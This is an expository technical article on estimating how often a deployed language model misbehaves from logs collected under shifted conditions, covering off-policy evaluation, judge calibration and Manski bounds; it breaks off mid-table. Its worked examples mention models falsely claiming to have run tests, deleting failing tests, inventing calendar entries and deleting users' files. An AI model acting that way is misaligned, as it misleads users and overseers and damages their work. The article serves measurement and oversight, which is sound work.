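# Partial identification of deployed model behaviour from logged data under distribution shift

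## What the logs record and what the current model does

Partial identification is a method for using data that are too incomplete to determine a single answer. The analyst reports the full range of values consistent with the data and a stated list of assumptions. Economists developed the method for problems such as surveys with missing answers and untried policies. It can also help companies that run large language models estimate how a deployed model behaves from logs collected under different conditions.

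Suppose a developer keeps conversations from the model it ran last season, and graders have labelled each response for some unwanted behaviour, such as claiming to have run a test that never ran. The developer now runs a different model and wants to know how often it shows this behaviour in current use. The old labels are relevant, and there may be millions of them, but they describe another model's responses to a somewhat different group of users.

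### The rate in the logs and the rate in use

Write $X$ for the context, meaning everything the model sees before it responds: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation so far, the user's message and any tool results. Write $Y$ for the response. The developer wants to know

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q,\; Y\sim \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid X)}\,[\,g(X,Y)\,].$$

Here $Q$ is the mix of contexts in current use, and $\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid X)$ is the current model's probability distribution over responses to $X$, with the tools and settings that users get. The label $g$ is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, so its average, $\theta$, is the behaviour rate. Rates for rare behaviours are easier to read per 100,000 responses, so $\theta = 0.0002$ becomes 20 per 100,000.

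What the developer can compute from the logs is

$$\theta_{\text{log}} = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P,\; Y\sim \pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid X)}\,[\,g_{\text{old}}(X,Y)\,],$$

where $P$ is the mix of contexts in the logs, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the logged model and $g_{\text{old}}$ is the grading of the time. The mix, the model and the grading may all differ between the two formulas.

### How the logs and current use differ

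A *response shift* is a difference in how the two models respond to the same context. For example, when a user asks for help with a failing test, the logged model might delete the test, while the current model repairs the code. This is the difference the developer usually cares about, because it reflects what training changed.

A *context shift* is a difference in what people send the model, and it can happen quickly. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Winter breaks explain some of the fall in coursework, and a rise in sign-ups brought in more casual users. A behaviour that occurs mainly in homework help would have become rarer over those months even if the model had not changed.

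An *environment shift* is a difference in tools, system state or sampling set-up between the test and current use. For example, a calendar tool may work for real users but return an error in the test, and the model, lacking the real entry, invents an appointment. In replay, the developer has the current model generate new responses to logged contexts. The problem is worst there because a stored conversation does not restore the files and web pages the conversation drew on. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, therefore measures this mismatch separately from changes in the contexts.

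A *grading shift* is a difference in how the same behaviour is labelled. Last season's graders counted an unrequested file edit only if it broke something, and this season's graders count every one. Keeping the instructions fixed does not remove the problem. Many developers use a second language model as the judge, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) points out that such a judge may favour certain styles, such as long answers. Its errors then depend on which model it is grading, so the relation between its score and a trusted label can change from one model to the next even when the judge stays the same.

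These shifts do not simply add up. Take an invented case with two kinds of context and no change in grading or environment:

| Context | Share in logs | Share now | Logged model, per 100,000 | Current model, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks with tools | 20% | 50% | 40 | 20 |
| Ordinary chat | 80% | 50% | 10 | 10 |

The logged rate is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16, and the true current rate is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15. A developer who accounts for the new model but keeps the old mix gets 12, while one who accounts for the new mix but keeps the old model's responses gets 25. The uncorrected logged rate is the closest of the three estimates only because the safer model and the riskier mix happen to offset each other. Williams and colleagues note that context and environment errors can also have opposite signs and partly cancel.

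$P$ also doesn't represent last season's full mix of contexts, because only some conversations reach the usable logs. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, the Enterprise product, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, through which other companies' software calls the model. They also dropped conversations with file attachments, which their processing pipeline could not handle. They acknowledge that their production rates best represent this filtered subset.

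Some use leaves no logs to analyse. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps neither the prompts nor the responses of eligible API customers once it has processed a request. For other API traffic, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, according to its *Your data* page, so older records may be gone before anyone needs them. Customers who opt out of retention may well use the model for different things from those who don't, and the remaining logs cannot show whether they do.

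### Identification and sampling error

More logs of the same kind would not solve any of this. Econometricians make this point with a standard distinction between *sampling error* and *identification* problems, which *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces to a 1949 paper by Tjalling Koopmans. Sampling error is the uncertainty that an infinite sample would remove. Identification problems are those that would remain even if the analyst knew the exact probability distribution of everything the data collection can record.

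A small survey shows the difference. A town asks a random sample of residents whether they own a bicycle. Of those asked, 80% answer, and 30% of the answers are yes. Let $m$ be the unknown share of bicycle owners among the people who did not answer. Then the share in the whole town is

$$0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times m = 0.24 + 0.2\,m.$$

The population share is 24% if none of the silent residents owns a bicycle and 44% if all of them do. The survey gives no information about $m$, so the share could be anywhere in that range.

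That range is the *identified set*, which contains all values compatible with the stated assumptions and unlimited data of the given kind. Econometricians call a quantity point-identified when the set contains one value, and *partially identified* when it contains more than one but still rules some out. The bounds of 24% and 44% are also *sharp*, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or more assumptions. We can check this by solving for $m$ at any value in the range. A town-wide share of 34%, for example, requires that half of the silent residents own bicycles, which no survey answer contradicts. It would also be true that the share lies between 20% and 50%, but those bounds would not be sharp. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020), a survey of the field, calls such a looser range an outer region and notes that it is often easier to work out and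 sometimes good enough.

A newspaper would usually report 30%, which assumes that the silent residents own bicycles at the same rate as those who answered, so $m = 0.30$. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It may be true, but it comes from the analyst, not the survey. Weaker assumptions give a range, though a narrower one than making no assumption would. If the analyst can defend only the claim that at most half of the silent residents own bicycles, the range is 24% to 34%.

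The bounds also have sampling error. If the town approached 1,000 people, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points on the lower bound and 3.1 on the upper. If it approached 100,000 people with the same response pattern, both margins would shrink to roughly 0.3 points, but the bounds would still be 20 points apart. In the BBVA Foundation's *The Frontiers of Knowledge Award goes to Charles Manski for incorporating uncertainty* (2026), the economist Iván Fernández Val gives the example of an election poll that contacts the entire electorate but still leaves a range of possible results because some people decline to answer.

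In his *Acceptance speech* (2026) for that award, Manski complained that researchers routinely measure and report the uncertainty that disappears in large samples, while assuming that their data are good. The complaint applies to model logs, where millions of labelled responses can make the confidence interval around $\theta_{\text{log}}$ very narrow even when $\theta_{\text{log}}$ is far from $\theta$.

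### Bounds before and after Manski

Economists and statisticians were deriving bounds long before the subject had a name. One early problem was to estimate the slope of a line relating $y$ to $x$ with only a noisy measurement of $x$. *Restricting Regression Slopes in the Errors-in-Variables Model by Bounding the Error Correlation* (Erickson, 1993) credits Corrado Gini with showing in 1921 that the true slope lies between the estimate from regressing $y$ on the noisy $x$ and the estimate implied by regressing the noisy $x$ on $y$. Manski describes Ragnar Frisch's 1934 treatment of the same problem as perhaps the first well-known contribution to the field.

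*Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production* (Marschak and Andrews, 1944) uses the economic theory of how firms optimise to derive bounds on production functions, which relate a firm's output to inputs such as labour and capital. Molinari counts this as arguably the first use of economic reasoning to obtain bounds.

Survey statisticians came close to the bicycle calculation in 1954, when William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a cautious way to handle people who don't respond, which was to find the largest error an estimate could have if nothing were known about why answers were missing. Cochran later played the idea down because he thought the resulting numbers were too large to be useful. This is a fair objection, and people have raised it against the method ever since.

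The modern literature starts with a study of homelessness. In December 1985, Irving Piliavin and Michael Sosin interviewed a random sample of homeless people in Minneapolis, and they wanted to know how many had a home six months later. *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski 1988), the discussion-paper version of an article published the following year, reports the results for the men. The researchers interviewed 106 men and found 64 of them again, of whom 21 had a home. If the missing 42 were similar to the rest, the share with a home would be 21/64, or 33%. Manski doubted this because he thought people who could not be found were probably worse off. Without any assumption about the missing men, the share lies between 21/106 and 63/106, or 20% and 59%.

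That range is wide, but it rules out some values and requires very few assumptions. In the same paper, Manski asked why nobody working on selectively missing outcomes had used such a simple bound before. He suspected a "historical fixation" on point identification and a common belief that bounds are hard to estimate and rarely informative.

The name "partial identification" came into common use only in the early 2000s. Molinari describes the routine that researchers had settled on by then. They first find the range of values that the data imply with almost no assumptions, then add assumptions step by step and report how much each one narrows the range. But conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them get stronger, a principle Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Partial identification is now a mainstream part of econometrics, though Manski reports that many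 researchers still regard only single-valued answers as useful.

### Off-policy evaluation and overlap

In machine learning, *off-policy evaluation* estimates how one policy would perform from data that a different policy produced. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, list medicine and recommender systems among its uses. For example, a website that has shown its visitors one selection of articles could use it to estimate how another selection would have done. For language models, the policy is the model and the action is an entire response. *OTROPE* (2026), which proposes one such method, describes the appeal of off-policy evaluation as being able to evaluate a model from past prompts, responses and feedback without the cost and risk of an experiment on live users.

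Textbook off-policy evaluation corrects only for the response shift and assumes that the contexts and grading are the same for both policies. One method is importance weighting, which weights each logged case by the ratio of its probability under the target policy to its probability under the logging policy. The textbook form also assumes that nobody can run the new policy yet. Landesberg and Narayan observe that language models are unusual here because generating text is cheap, while trustworthy grading is expensive. Cheap generation makes replay possible.

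Methods that rely on the logs alone need *overlap*, meaning that everything possible under the target must have positive probability in the logs. For responses, this means that $\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x) > 0$ wherever $\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) > 0$. If the contexts differ too, any context possible under $Q$ must also be possible under $P$. For example, if the current model can send email but the logged model could not, the logs contain no sent emails, however many records they hold. Khan and colleagues treat missing overlap as an identification problem and bound the part of the answer that the logs do not cover.

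Long responses cause a similar problem even when overlap holds in theory. Suppose each token (a word or piece of a word) in the current model's typical responses is 1% less likely under the logged model. A 1,000-token response is then about 23,000 times less likely under the logged model. Landesberg and Narayan show that the logs' coverage of a new model's typical responses can fall exponentially with length in this way. This is technically sampling error, since an infinite log would contain every such response many times. But real logs are finite, so for a model that writes long answers the practical result is much the same as with the missing email tool.

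## Correcting logged data for one shift at a time

Each kind of shift has a standard correction, and a developer with decent logs can usually apply at least one. Each correction is sound when its conditions hold, but it leaves some shifts uncorrected, and the developer cannot tell from the corrected number whether those are small or large.

*Response weighting* multiplies each logged label by

$$w(x,y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)},$$

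so a response three times as likely under the current model counts three times. *Replay* has the same aim but needs no weights. Williams and colleagues, for instance, regenerate only the next response, not the rest of the conversation. *Context reweighting* multiplies each logged label by $r(x)=\frac{dQ}{dP}(x)$, which is how many times likelier the context is in current use than in the logs. *Regrading* leaves the old responses alone and labels them again under the current instructions.

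| Correction | What the developer needs | Shift it removes | Shifts it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response weighting | The probability of each logged response under both models | Response | Context, environment, grading |
| Replay | The current model, working copies of its tools, new labels | Response, and grading if the new labels follow the current standard | Context, environment |
| Context reweighting | A sample of contexts from current use | Context | Response, environment, grading |
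| Regrading | The stored responses and the current graders | Grading | Response, context, environment |

### What a perfect response correction estimates

Write $m(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\,g(x,y)$ for the current model's rate of the behaviour in context $x$, and $m_{\text{old}}(x)$ for the logged model's rate. Suppose the developer has unlimited logs, full overlap, exact probabilities and unchanged grading. The weighted average is then

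$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P,\,Y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[w\,g]=\sum_x P(x)\sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\,g(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}[m(X)].$$

The weight cancels the old model but leaves $P$ unchanged, because it does not depend on how common a context is. The result is $\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}[m(X)]$, which is also what a perfect replay of the logged contexts would give, but the developer wanted $\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}[m(X)]$. Context reweighting corrects the distribution of contexts but not the change of model, so it gives $\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}[m_{\text{old}}(X)]$, the old model's rate in today's traffic.

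Suppose the old model misbehaves in 1% of chat contexts and 2% of agentic ones, where the model carries out a task with tools. The new model misbehaves in 1% of chat contexts and 6% of agentic ones, and the agentic share of use has risen from 10% to 50%.

- The logs show 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1%.
- Correcting only the responses gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5%.
- Correcting only the contexts gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5%.
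- The true current rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5%.

The two single corrections agree, which a developer could easily mistake for confirmation that they are right. Each raises the logged rate by 0.4 points, so adding both increases gives 1.9%, which is only a little over half the true rate.

The missing 1.6 points come from an interaction. The difference between the true rate and the logged rate splits exactly into three parts:

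$$\theta-\theta_{\text{log}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P[m-m_{\text{old}}]}_{\text{responses}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[m_{\text{old}}]-\mathbb{E}_P[m_{\text{old}}]}_{\text{contexts}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_P\big(r,\;m-m_{\text{old}}\big)}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

The last term is the covariance, across logged contexts, between how much more common a context has become and how much worse the model has become in it. In the example, both changes affect agentic work. The new model adds 4 points there, and the agentic share grows by 40 points, so the interaction is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points. It would be zero if the new model were worse by the same amount in every context, or if the mix of contexts had stayed the same.

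The interaction is likely to be sizeable for language models, because when a developer trains a model to do more agentic work, its behaviour changes mostly on that work, and users bring it more of that work because it has improved. The interaction can have either sign, since training may also make the model safer in the contexts that are becoming more common.

Off-policy evaluation developed around problems where it was more reasonable to assume that the contexts don't change. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, treat the mix of contexts as fixed and point out that this makes the work much easier, because the analyst needs ratios only for the actions. Actions usually have few dimensions, while contexts such as user profiles can have very many. With language models, the contexts shift as well, and the action is a long text, which also has many dimensions.

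### Likelihood ratios on long texts

Small differences per token compound over a long response, because its weight is a product over tokens:

$$w(x,y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

A rough calculation shows how much precision is lost. The logarithm of the weight is a sum of $T$ terms. Suppose these vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two models typically differ by about 10% in the probability they assign to a token. After 1,000 tokens, the logarithm has a variance of 1,000 × 0.1² = 10.

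Statisticians measure this loss of precision by the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is roughly the number of unweighted cases that would give the same precision. If the logarithms of the weights are approximately normal, the effective sample size here is a fraction $e^{-10}$ of the actual one, or about 1 in 22,000, so a million logged responses would have an effective sample size of about 45.

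Taking the $T$-th root of the weight makes the weights less extreme and puts long and short responses on the same scale, but it changes what is being estimated. Two responses with the same ratio at every token get the same root even if one is ten times as long, and their true weights may differ by a factor of thousands. *VESPO* (2026), which deals with training a model on text that another model wrote, identifies this as a bias that depends on length.

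Landesberg and Narayan tried response weighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Their logged model was Llama 3.3 70B, and one of the targets was the same model with the same system prompt and a different random seed. Every weight for that target should have been 1, which would have made the effective sample size roughly 100% of the log, but it was 26%. They obtained the response probabilities by feeding each logged response back through the model, and they suspect that mismatched tokenisation and randomness in the provider's API corrupted the results. For the three targets that differed from the logged model, the effective sample size was below 1%.

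Smoothing the weights then raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the estimates still ordered only 47% of model pairs correctly, slightly worse than chance. Smoothing can spread weight more evenly over the logged responses, but it cannot add responses that the old model rarely writes. For the three different targets, only 19% to 49% of logged responses fell in the region that holds 90% of the target's own responses. Generating new responses and scoring them with a calibrated judge ordered 94% of pairs correctly.

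### Matching responses by meaning

*OTROPE* does not use probabilities, so it also works for models whose providers do not reveal them. The analyst starts with a small set of old responses that people have graded and a set of ungraded responses from the new model. An automatic judge scores both sets. An embedding model then turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together.

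The next step is to choose weights $\omega_i$ for the graded responses so that, as a weighted cloud of points, they lie as close as possible to the new responses. *Optimal transport* measures closeness as the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. Since the weights may take any non-negative values that sum to one, this distance is smallest when each new response is matched to its nearest graded neighbour. Each graded response therefore gets a weight equal to the share of new responses nearest to it. In practice, the method smooths this matching over several neighbours.

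With $N$ new responses, human labels $g_i$ and judge scores $\hat g$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i\,\big[g_i-\hat g(x_i,y_i)\big].$$

The estimate starts with the judge's rate for the new model and corrects it using the judge's errors on similar old responses. Suppose the judge understates the behaviour rate by 1 percentage point in short answers and 5 points in long ones, and long answers have risen from 20% of responses under the old model to 80% under the new one. Weighting the old responses equally, as in the older method of prediction-powered inference, gives a correction of 1.8 points, while weighting them to match the new responses gives 4.2 points.

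This works only if the new responses have graded neighbours and the judge's error changes smoothly with meaning. The smoothness condition is a serious restriction for some behaviours. "All tests pass" after a real test run and "all tests pass" without one may have nearly the same embedding, although only the second is a false claim.

*OTROPE* also assumes that both models receive prompts from the same distribution. If both sets of prompts come from the logs, even a perfect estimate equals $\mathbb{E}_P[m(X)]$, which is 1.5% in the example above. The calculation still works if an analyst takes the new prompts from current use, because the method matches prompts and responses together. But the paper's argument that the old data will contain close neighbours relies partly on the shared prompt distribution, so the analyst would have to check for close neighbours separately.

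In tests on human preference data, the method estimated how often people would prefer a given model's answers to those of its rivals. For GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena data, with one way of combining several small judges, the method's average error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for prediction-powered inference and 41.4 for plain importance weighting. Across all four targets and both ways of combining the judges, the errors ran from 1 to about 10 points. Estimates with errors of this size are useful for a win rate but far too coarse for a behaviour that occurs 20 times per 100,000 responses. More labels may reduce the error only slowly, because one term in the error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $n$ is the number of labels and $d_0$ is the effective number of dimensions in the embedded data. With ten dimensions, halving that term takes about a thousand times as many labels.

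### Fresh labels in each new setting

Methods that rely on a judge need a way to detect when it is no longer reliable. Landesberg and Narayan do this by collecting new labels in each setting. They first use a small set of trusted labels on the old model's responses to fit a function $f$ that converts judge scores into expected labels. For each new model, time period or group of users, they then collect roughly 50 to 200 more trusted labels and compute the average of the label minus $f$. This average estimates the calibrated judge's average error in that setting. If it differs clearly from zero, the developer either recalibrates or declines to report a rate.

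In their experiment, GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, and the judge was a model about sixteen times cheaper. The old calibration passed for the reseeded copy, for a larger Llama model and for a changed system prompt. It failed for a model instructed to be unhelpful, whose responses the calibrated judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. That model was still correctly ranked last, despite the large error in its score. In a separate coding test, GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers by 0.065.

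The check is unreliable for rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in 20 of every 100,000 responses, a random sample of 200 labelled responses would contain 0.04 cases on average, so a judge could miss every case and still pass. Errors can also cancel in the average, which is why Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking separate score bands when more depends on the answer.

Context shift can also bias calibrated estimates. In a test on pairs of Arena responses, lowering the share of positive cases in the calibration set to 30%, while the test set stayed near 51%, made the calibrated estimate 0.14 too low. Raising the share to 70% made it 0.14 too high. An older correction based on the judge's miss and false-alarm rates had an average bias below 0.007, because those rates need not change when a behaviour becomes more common. That correction was noisier when the two sets matched, so neither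 method is better in all conditions. A developer whose traffic has moved towards riskier contexts should probably use the older correction, which tolerates a changed base rate, or collect new calibration labels.

### Replay with a small randomised experiment

So far the label has depended only on the context and the response, but a user's rating can also depend on the user's preferences. A user who likes short answers may choose a terse model and also rate it highly, so the terse model's average rating reflects who chose it as well as how it writes. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, work out what a developer needs to remove this bias.

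Let $U$ be whatever the logs don't record about the user, $A$ the model, $Y$ its response and $R$ the user's rating. The developer has a large log in which users chose their own models, a small experiment that assigned models at random, and a replay system that can run any of the models on a stored context. Define $s(x,y)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid X=x,Y=y]$ in the experiment, which is the average rating that response $y$ gets in context $x$. The theorem says that the value of model $a$ in context $x$ is

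$$m_a(x)=\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\pi_a(\cdot\mid x)}[\,s(x,Y)\,].$$

Identification uses the responses from replay and the scoring rule from the experiment. The log does not contribute to identification, however large it is, though it can reduce sampling error afterwards. The result requires five assumptions.

- A1, randomisation: in the experiment, the choice of model is unrelated to $U$.
- A2, valid replay: the replay system produces responses with the same probabilities as real use, and only responses that could also occur in the experiment.
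- A3, stable ratings: the same kind of user rates the same response to the same context in the same way in the log, the experiment and later use.
- A4, no hidden influence on the response: once the context and model are fixed, $U$ does not affect what the model writes.
- A5, matching contexts: the experiment has the same mix of contexts as the use the developer wants to measure.

In the proof, A1 and A4 together make $U$ independent of both the model and the response, given the context. The users who received a particular response in the experiment are therefore the ordinary mix for that context, and $s(x,y)$ averages over that mix. A3 means the same scoring rule applies in later use, and A2 lets the developer average it over replayed responses. A5 is needed only at the end, to combine the values for separate contexts into one overall rate.

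A context shift violates A5. If the experiment took place when 10% of use was agentic, the overall rate in the earlier example comes out at 1.5% instead of 3.5%. The rates for separate contexts are still 1% for chat and 6% for agentic work, so the developer might average them using today's shares. Jin and Syrgkanis's theorem doesn't cover that step, which requires a further assumption because the function $s$ averages over the users who brought each context at the time of the experiment. If the newcomers to agentic work are less experienced and rate the same response differently, the 6% is also out of date.

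Conversations of several turns violate A4. An impatient user writes a different second message from a patient one, and the model's later responses depend on that message, so the rest of the conversation depends on $U$ even given the opening context and the model. The developer could treat each response separately, with the whole conversation so far as its context. A4 then holds for each response, but a model's earlier replies become part of its later contexts. Each model therefore produces its own mix of contexts, and replaying the logged contexts no longer represents that mix.

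For agents that take many steps, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes learning a simulator from logged runs and letting the new model act inside it. This avoids likelihood ratios, but it relies on the simulator being accurate wherever the new model does something the old one did not.

The theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment, so to apply it to an unreleased model, the developer must first give that model to some users. A developer whose graders apply fixed instructions to the text alone needs the experiment less, since $U$ cannot affect such labels.

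Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using the log after identification on two benchmarks, one of summaries of 48 news articles by 20 models and the other of proposed fixes for software bugs. They measured *regret*, the value lost by not choosing the best model for each context. For summaries, with 2,000 logged ratings and 20 experimental ones, regret was 0.0170 without the log and 0.0128 with the best method that used it. With 200 experimental ratings, regret was lower without the log (0.0121) than with it (0.0128).

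Both benchmarks simulated their logs and experiments by resampling the same stored responses, so the comparison tests the estimators but not the theorem's assumptions. In the summary benchmark, the method with the worst average rank for choosing models was the most accurate of the four tested at estimating a model's overall value, when it used the scoring rule directly. Its typical error was 0.020, against 0.084 for the method that used only the experiment. Success at picking the better model is therefore weak evidence that a method estimates levels such as rates accurately.

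### Correcting the model and the contexts together

Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, correct both shifts at once. They need logged contexts, responses and labels, plus a sample of contexts from current use. The current contexts need no responses or labels. In its simplest form the correction multiplies the two weights, and the cancellation from before now works for both factors:

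$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P,\,Y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[\,r\,w\,g\,]=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}[m(X)]=\theta.$$

In the example, agentic contexts are five times as common as before, and the new model misbehaves in them three times as often, so each logged agentic failure has a weight of 5 × 3 = 15. These failures make up 0.1 × 2% = 0.2% of the log, so they contribute 15 × 0.2 = 3 percentage points. Chat failures make up 0.9% of the log and have a weight of 5/9, so they contribute 0.5 points. The total is 3.5%, which is the correct answer.

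Their preferred estimator adds a prediction $\hat f(x,y)$ of the label:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i\in\text{logs}}\hat r(x_i)\,\hat w(x_i,y_i)\,\big[g_i-\hat f(x_i,y_i)\big]+\frac1N\sum_{j\in\text{current}}\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x_j)}\big[\hat f(x_j,Y)\big].$$

For a language model, computing the second sum means replaying current contexts and having a judge grade the responses. The first sum uses the old labels to correct the judge's grades. The estimator is *doubly robust*, meaning that with enough data it reaches the right answer if either the weights or the predictions are right. If $\hat f$ is correct, the bracket averages to zero whatever the weights are, and if the weights are correct, the errors of $\hat f$ in the two sums cancel.

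The ordinary doubly robust estimator ignores $r$, so when contexts shift it is right only if the predictions are right. Kato and colleagues point out that knowing the old model's probabilities exactly does not remove this dependence, because the developer must still estimate $r$ from the two samples of contexts.

Their guarantees also require both ratios to stay below fixed limits, and the best achievable variance contains $r^2w^2$. The context weights alone are manageable in the example, where they reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 cases to 360. Multiplying them by response weights for long texts brings back the earlier problem of weights computed over many tokens. Kato and colleagues tested the estimator on small classification datasets with few possible actions. On one dataset its mean squared error was between 0.019 and 0.037, while a weights-only version had errors between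 0.233 and 0.576. On another, where the logged actions were uniformly random, the weights-only version did much better than the estimator, with an error of 0.022 against 0.154. Even the smallest of these errors is large for rewards between 0 and 1, since a mean squared error of 0.019 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.14.

A developer who can replay current contexts could also grade a sample of the resulting responses directly, without using weights. Reweighting old labels is worthwhile mainly when trusted grading is expensive, or when the behaviour is so rare that an affordable new sample would contain hardly any cases.

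Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, try instead to make the predictions safer, using a regression that follows the logs where they are dense and moves towards a preset default value where the target has many cases and the logs have few. It beat the competing methods in over 90% of test conditions when only the policy changed and in over 72% when the contexts could change too. But where the logs are thin, the estimate is largely the default. In the earlier paper, Liu and colleagues suggest using the midpoint of the possible rewards when nothing better is known, which for a yes-or-no behaviour would be 50%. A developer studying a rare failure would have to choose another default, and that choice could determine the result.

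All these joint corrections require contexts from the period of interest. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) notes that no contexts are available for a future period, so the analyst cannot compute $r$. Before a release, a developer can correct for last week's contexts but has to make assumptions about next month's.

Missing responses are harder to notice, because the formula still returns a number. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, give the resulting bias for response weighting. In the notation used here, the estimate falls short by

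$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\Big[\sum_{y:\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid X)=0}\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid X)\,g(X,y)\Big].$$

Weighting thus counts every response the old model could not produce as free of the behaviour. If 5% of the new model's responses to logged contexts use an email tool that the old model lacked, and a tenth of those show the behaviour, the estimate is half a percentage point too low. Natsubori and colleagues fill such gaps with logs from similar settings where the action was already in use, such as another hospital that already gives a treatment. A developer might use logs from another product with the same email tool. If no such product exists, the developer cannot calculate the shortfall from the logs, because they do not show how often responses that use the tool show the behaviour.

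## Worst-case bounds for behaviour the logs do not cover

Suppose the developer's assistant can now delete files, using a tool that the logged version didn't have. As with the email tool, response weighting would count every deletion as harmless. An analyst who rescales the weights to sum to one instead assumes that deletions go wrong as often as everything else the assistant does. The logs support neither assumption, so worst-case bounds, or *Manski bounds*, cover both extremes, from no uncovered case showing the behaviour to all of them showing it.

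### Deriving the bounds

A case here is a context together with the current model's response to it, and the logs cover it if they contain comparable cases. Let $\varepsilon$ be the uncovered share of cases, $r$ the behaviour rate among covered cases and $u$ the rate among uncovered ones. Then

$$\theta=(1-\varepsilon)\,r+\varepsilon\,u.$$

The developer can estimate $r$ from the logs, with the corrections already described, and can estimate $\varepsilon$ by counting how often current responses do something the logs lack. The logs contain no information about $u$, but $u$ is a share, so it lies between 0 and 1. Therefore

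$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;(1-\varepsilon)\,r+\varepsilon,$$

which proves that the bounds are valid.

To prove that the bounds are sharp, we can pick any value $t$ in the interval and set $u=\big(t-(1-\varepsilon)r\big)/\varepsilon$. This $u$ lies between 0 and 1, so in some possible world the covered cases match the logs and a share $u$ of the uncovered cases shows the behaviour. The rate in that world is $t$. Every world built this way has the same logs, so no analysis of the logs can rule $t$ out.

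The interval is exactly $\varepsilon$ wide, however many records there are. Molinari notes that narrowing such an interval requires different and better data, such as data with fewer missing outcomes.

The width of the worst-case bounds doesn't depend on the behaviour rate. Manski pointed out in 1988 that researchers can therefore work out how informative the bounds will be for any outcome from the share of missing cases alone. A developer who learns from replay that 15% of current responses use a new tool knows, before any grading, that the interval for every yes-or-no behaviour will be 15 points wide.

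The same argument works for other bounded scores. If graders rate severity from 0 to 10, the interval for the average is $10\varepsilon$ wide. The average amount of money lost has no upper bound, because a single uncovered case could cost any amount. But the share of cases that cost more than $1,000 does have bounds, because each case either exceeds that amount or doesn't. Percentiles often have bounds too. With 15% of cases uncovered, the median loss can be no higher than the 59th percentile among covered cases, but the 90th percentile has no upper bound, because the uncovered cases could make up the entire top tenth.

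The width of the bounds depends on which responses count as comparable. Almost no long response repeats a logged one word for word, so requiring identical responses would put $\varepsilon$ close to 1 and make the bounds nearly useless. In practice the analyst sorts responses into kinds, such as those that call the delete tool and those that don't. Broader kinds make $\varepsilon$ smaller, but the bounds then rely more on the assumption that current responses of a given kind fail as often as logged responses of that kind. The worst-case calculation does not protect against errors in that assumption, because it only varies $u$.

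A behaviour may be missing from the logs because the logged model could not do it or because it had not done it yet. If the model had the delete tool but did not use it in its first million responses, a long enough log would eventually contain some deletions. The gap would then be due to sampling error, and the bounds would still be valid but wider than an unlimited log would require.

### An assistant that has started deleting files

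Suppose the logged version never deleted files, but the current version does so in 30% of agentic contexts. Graders mark a response as a failure when it sets the user's task back. Chat responses fail 1% of the time, and agentic responses without a deletion fail 4% of the time. Nobody knows how often responses with a deletion fail. Replay can count the deletions, but without the user's files, graders often can't tell whether the user still needed what the assistant deleted.

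| Kind of case | Share of cases if 10% of use is agentic | Share of cases if 50% of use is agentic | Failure rate |
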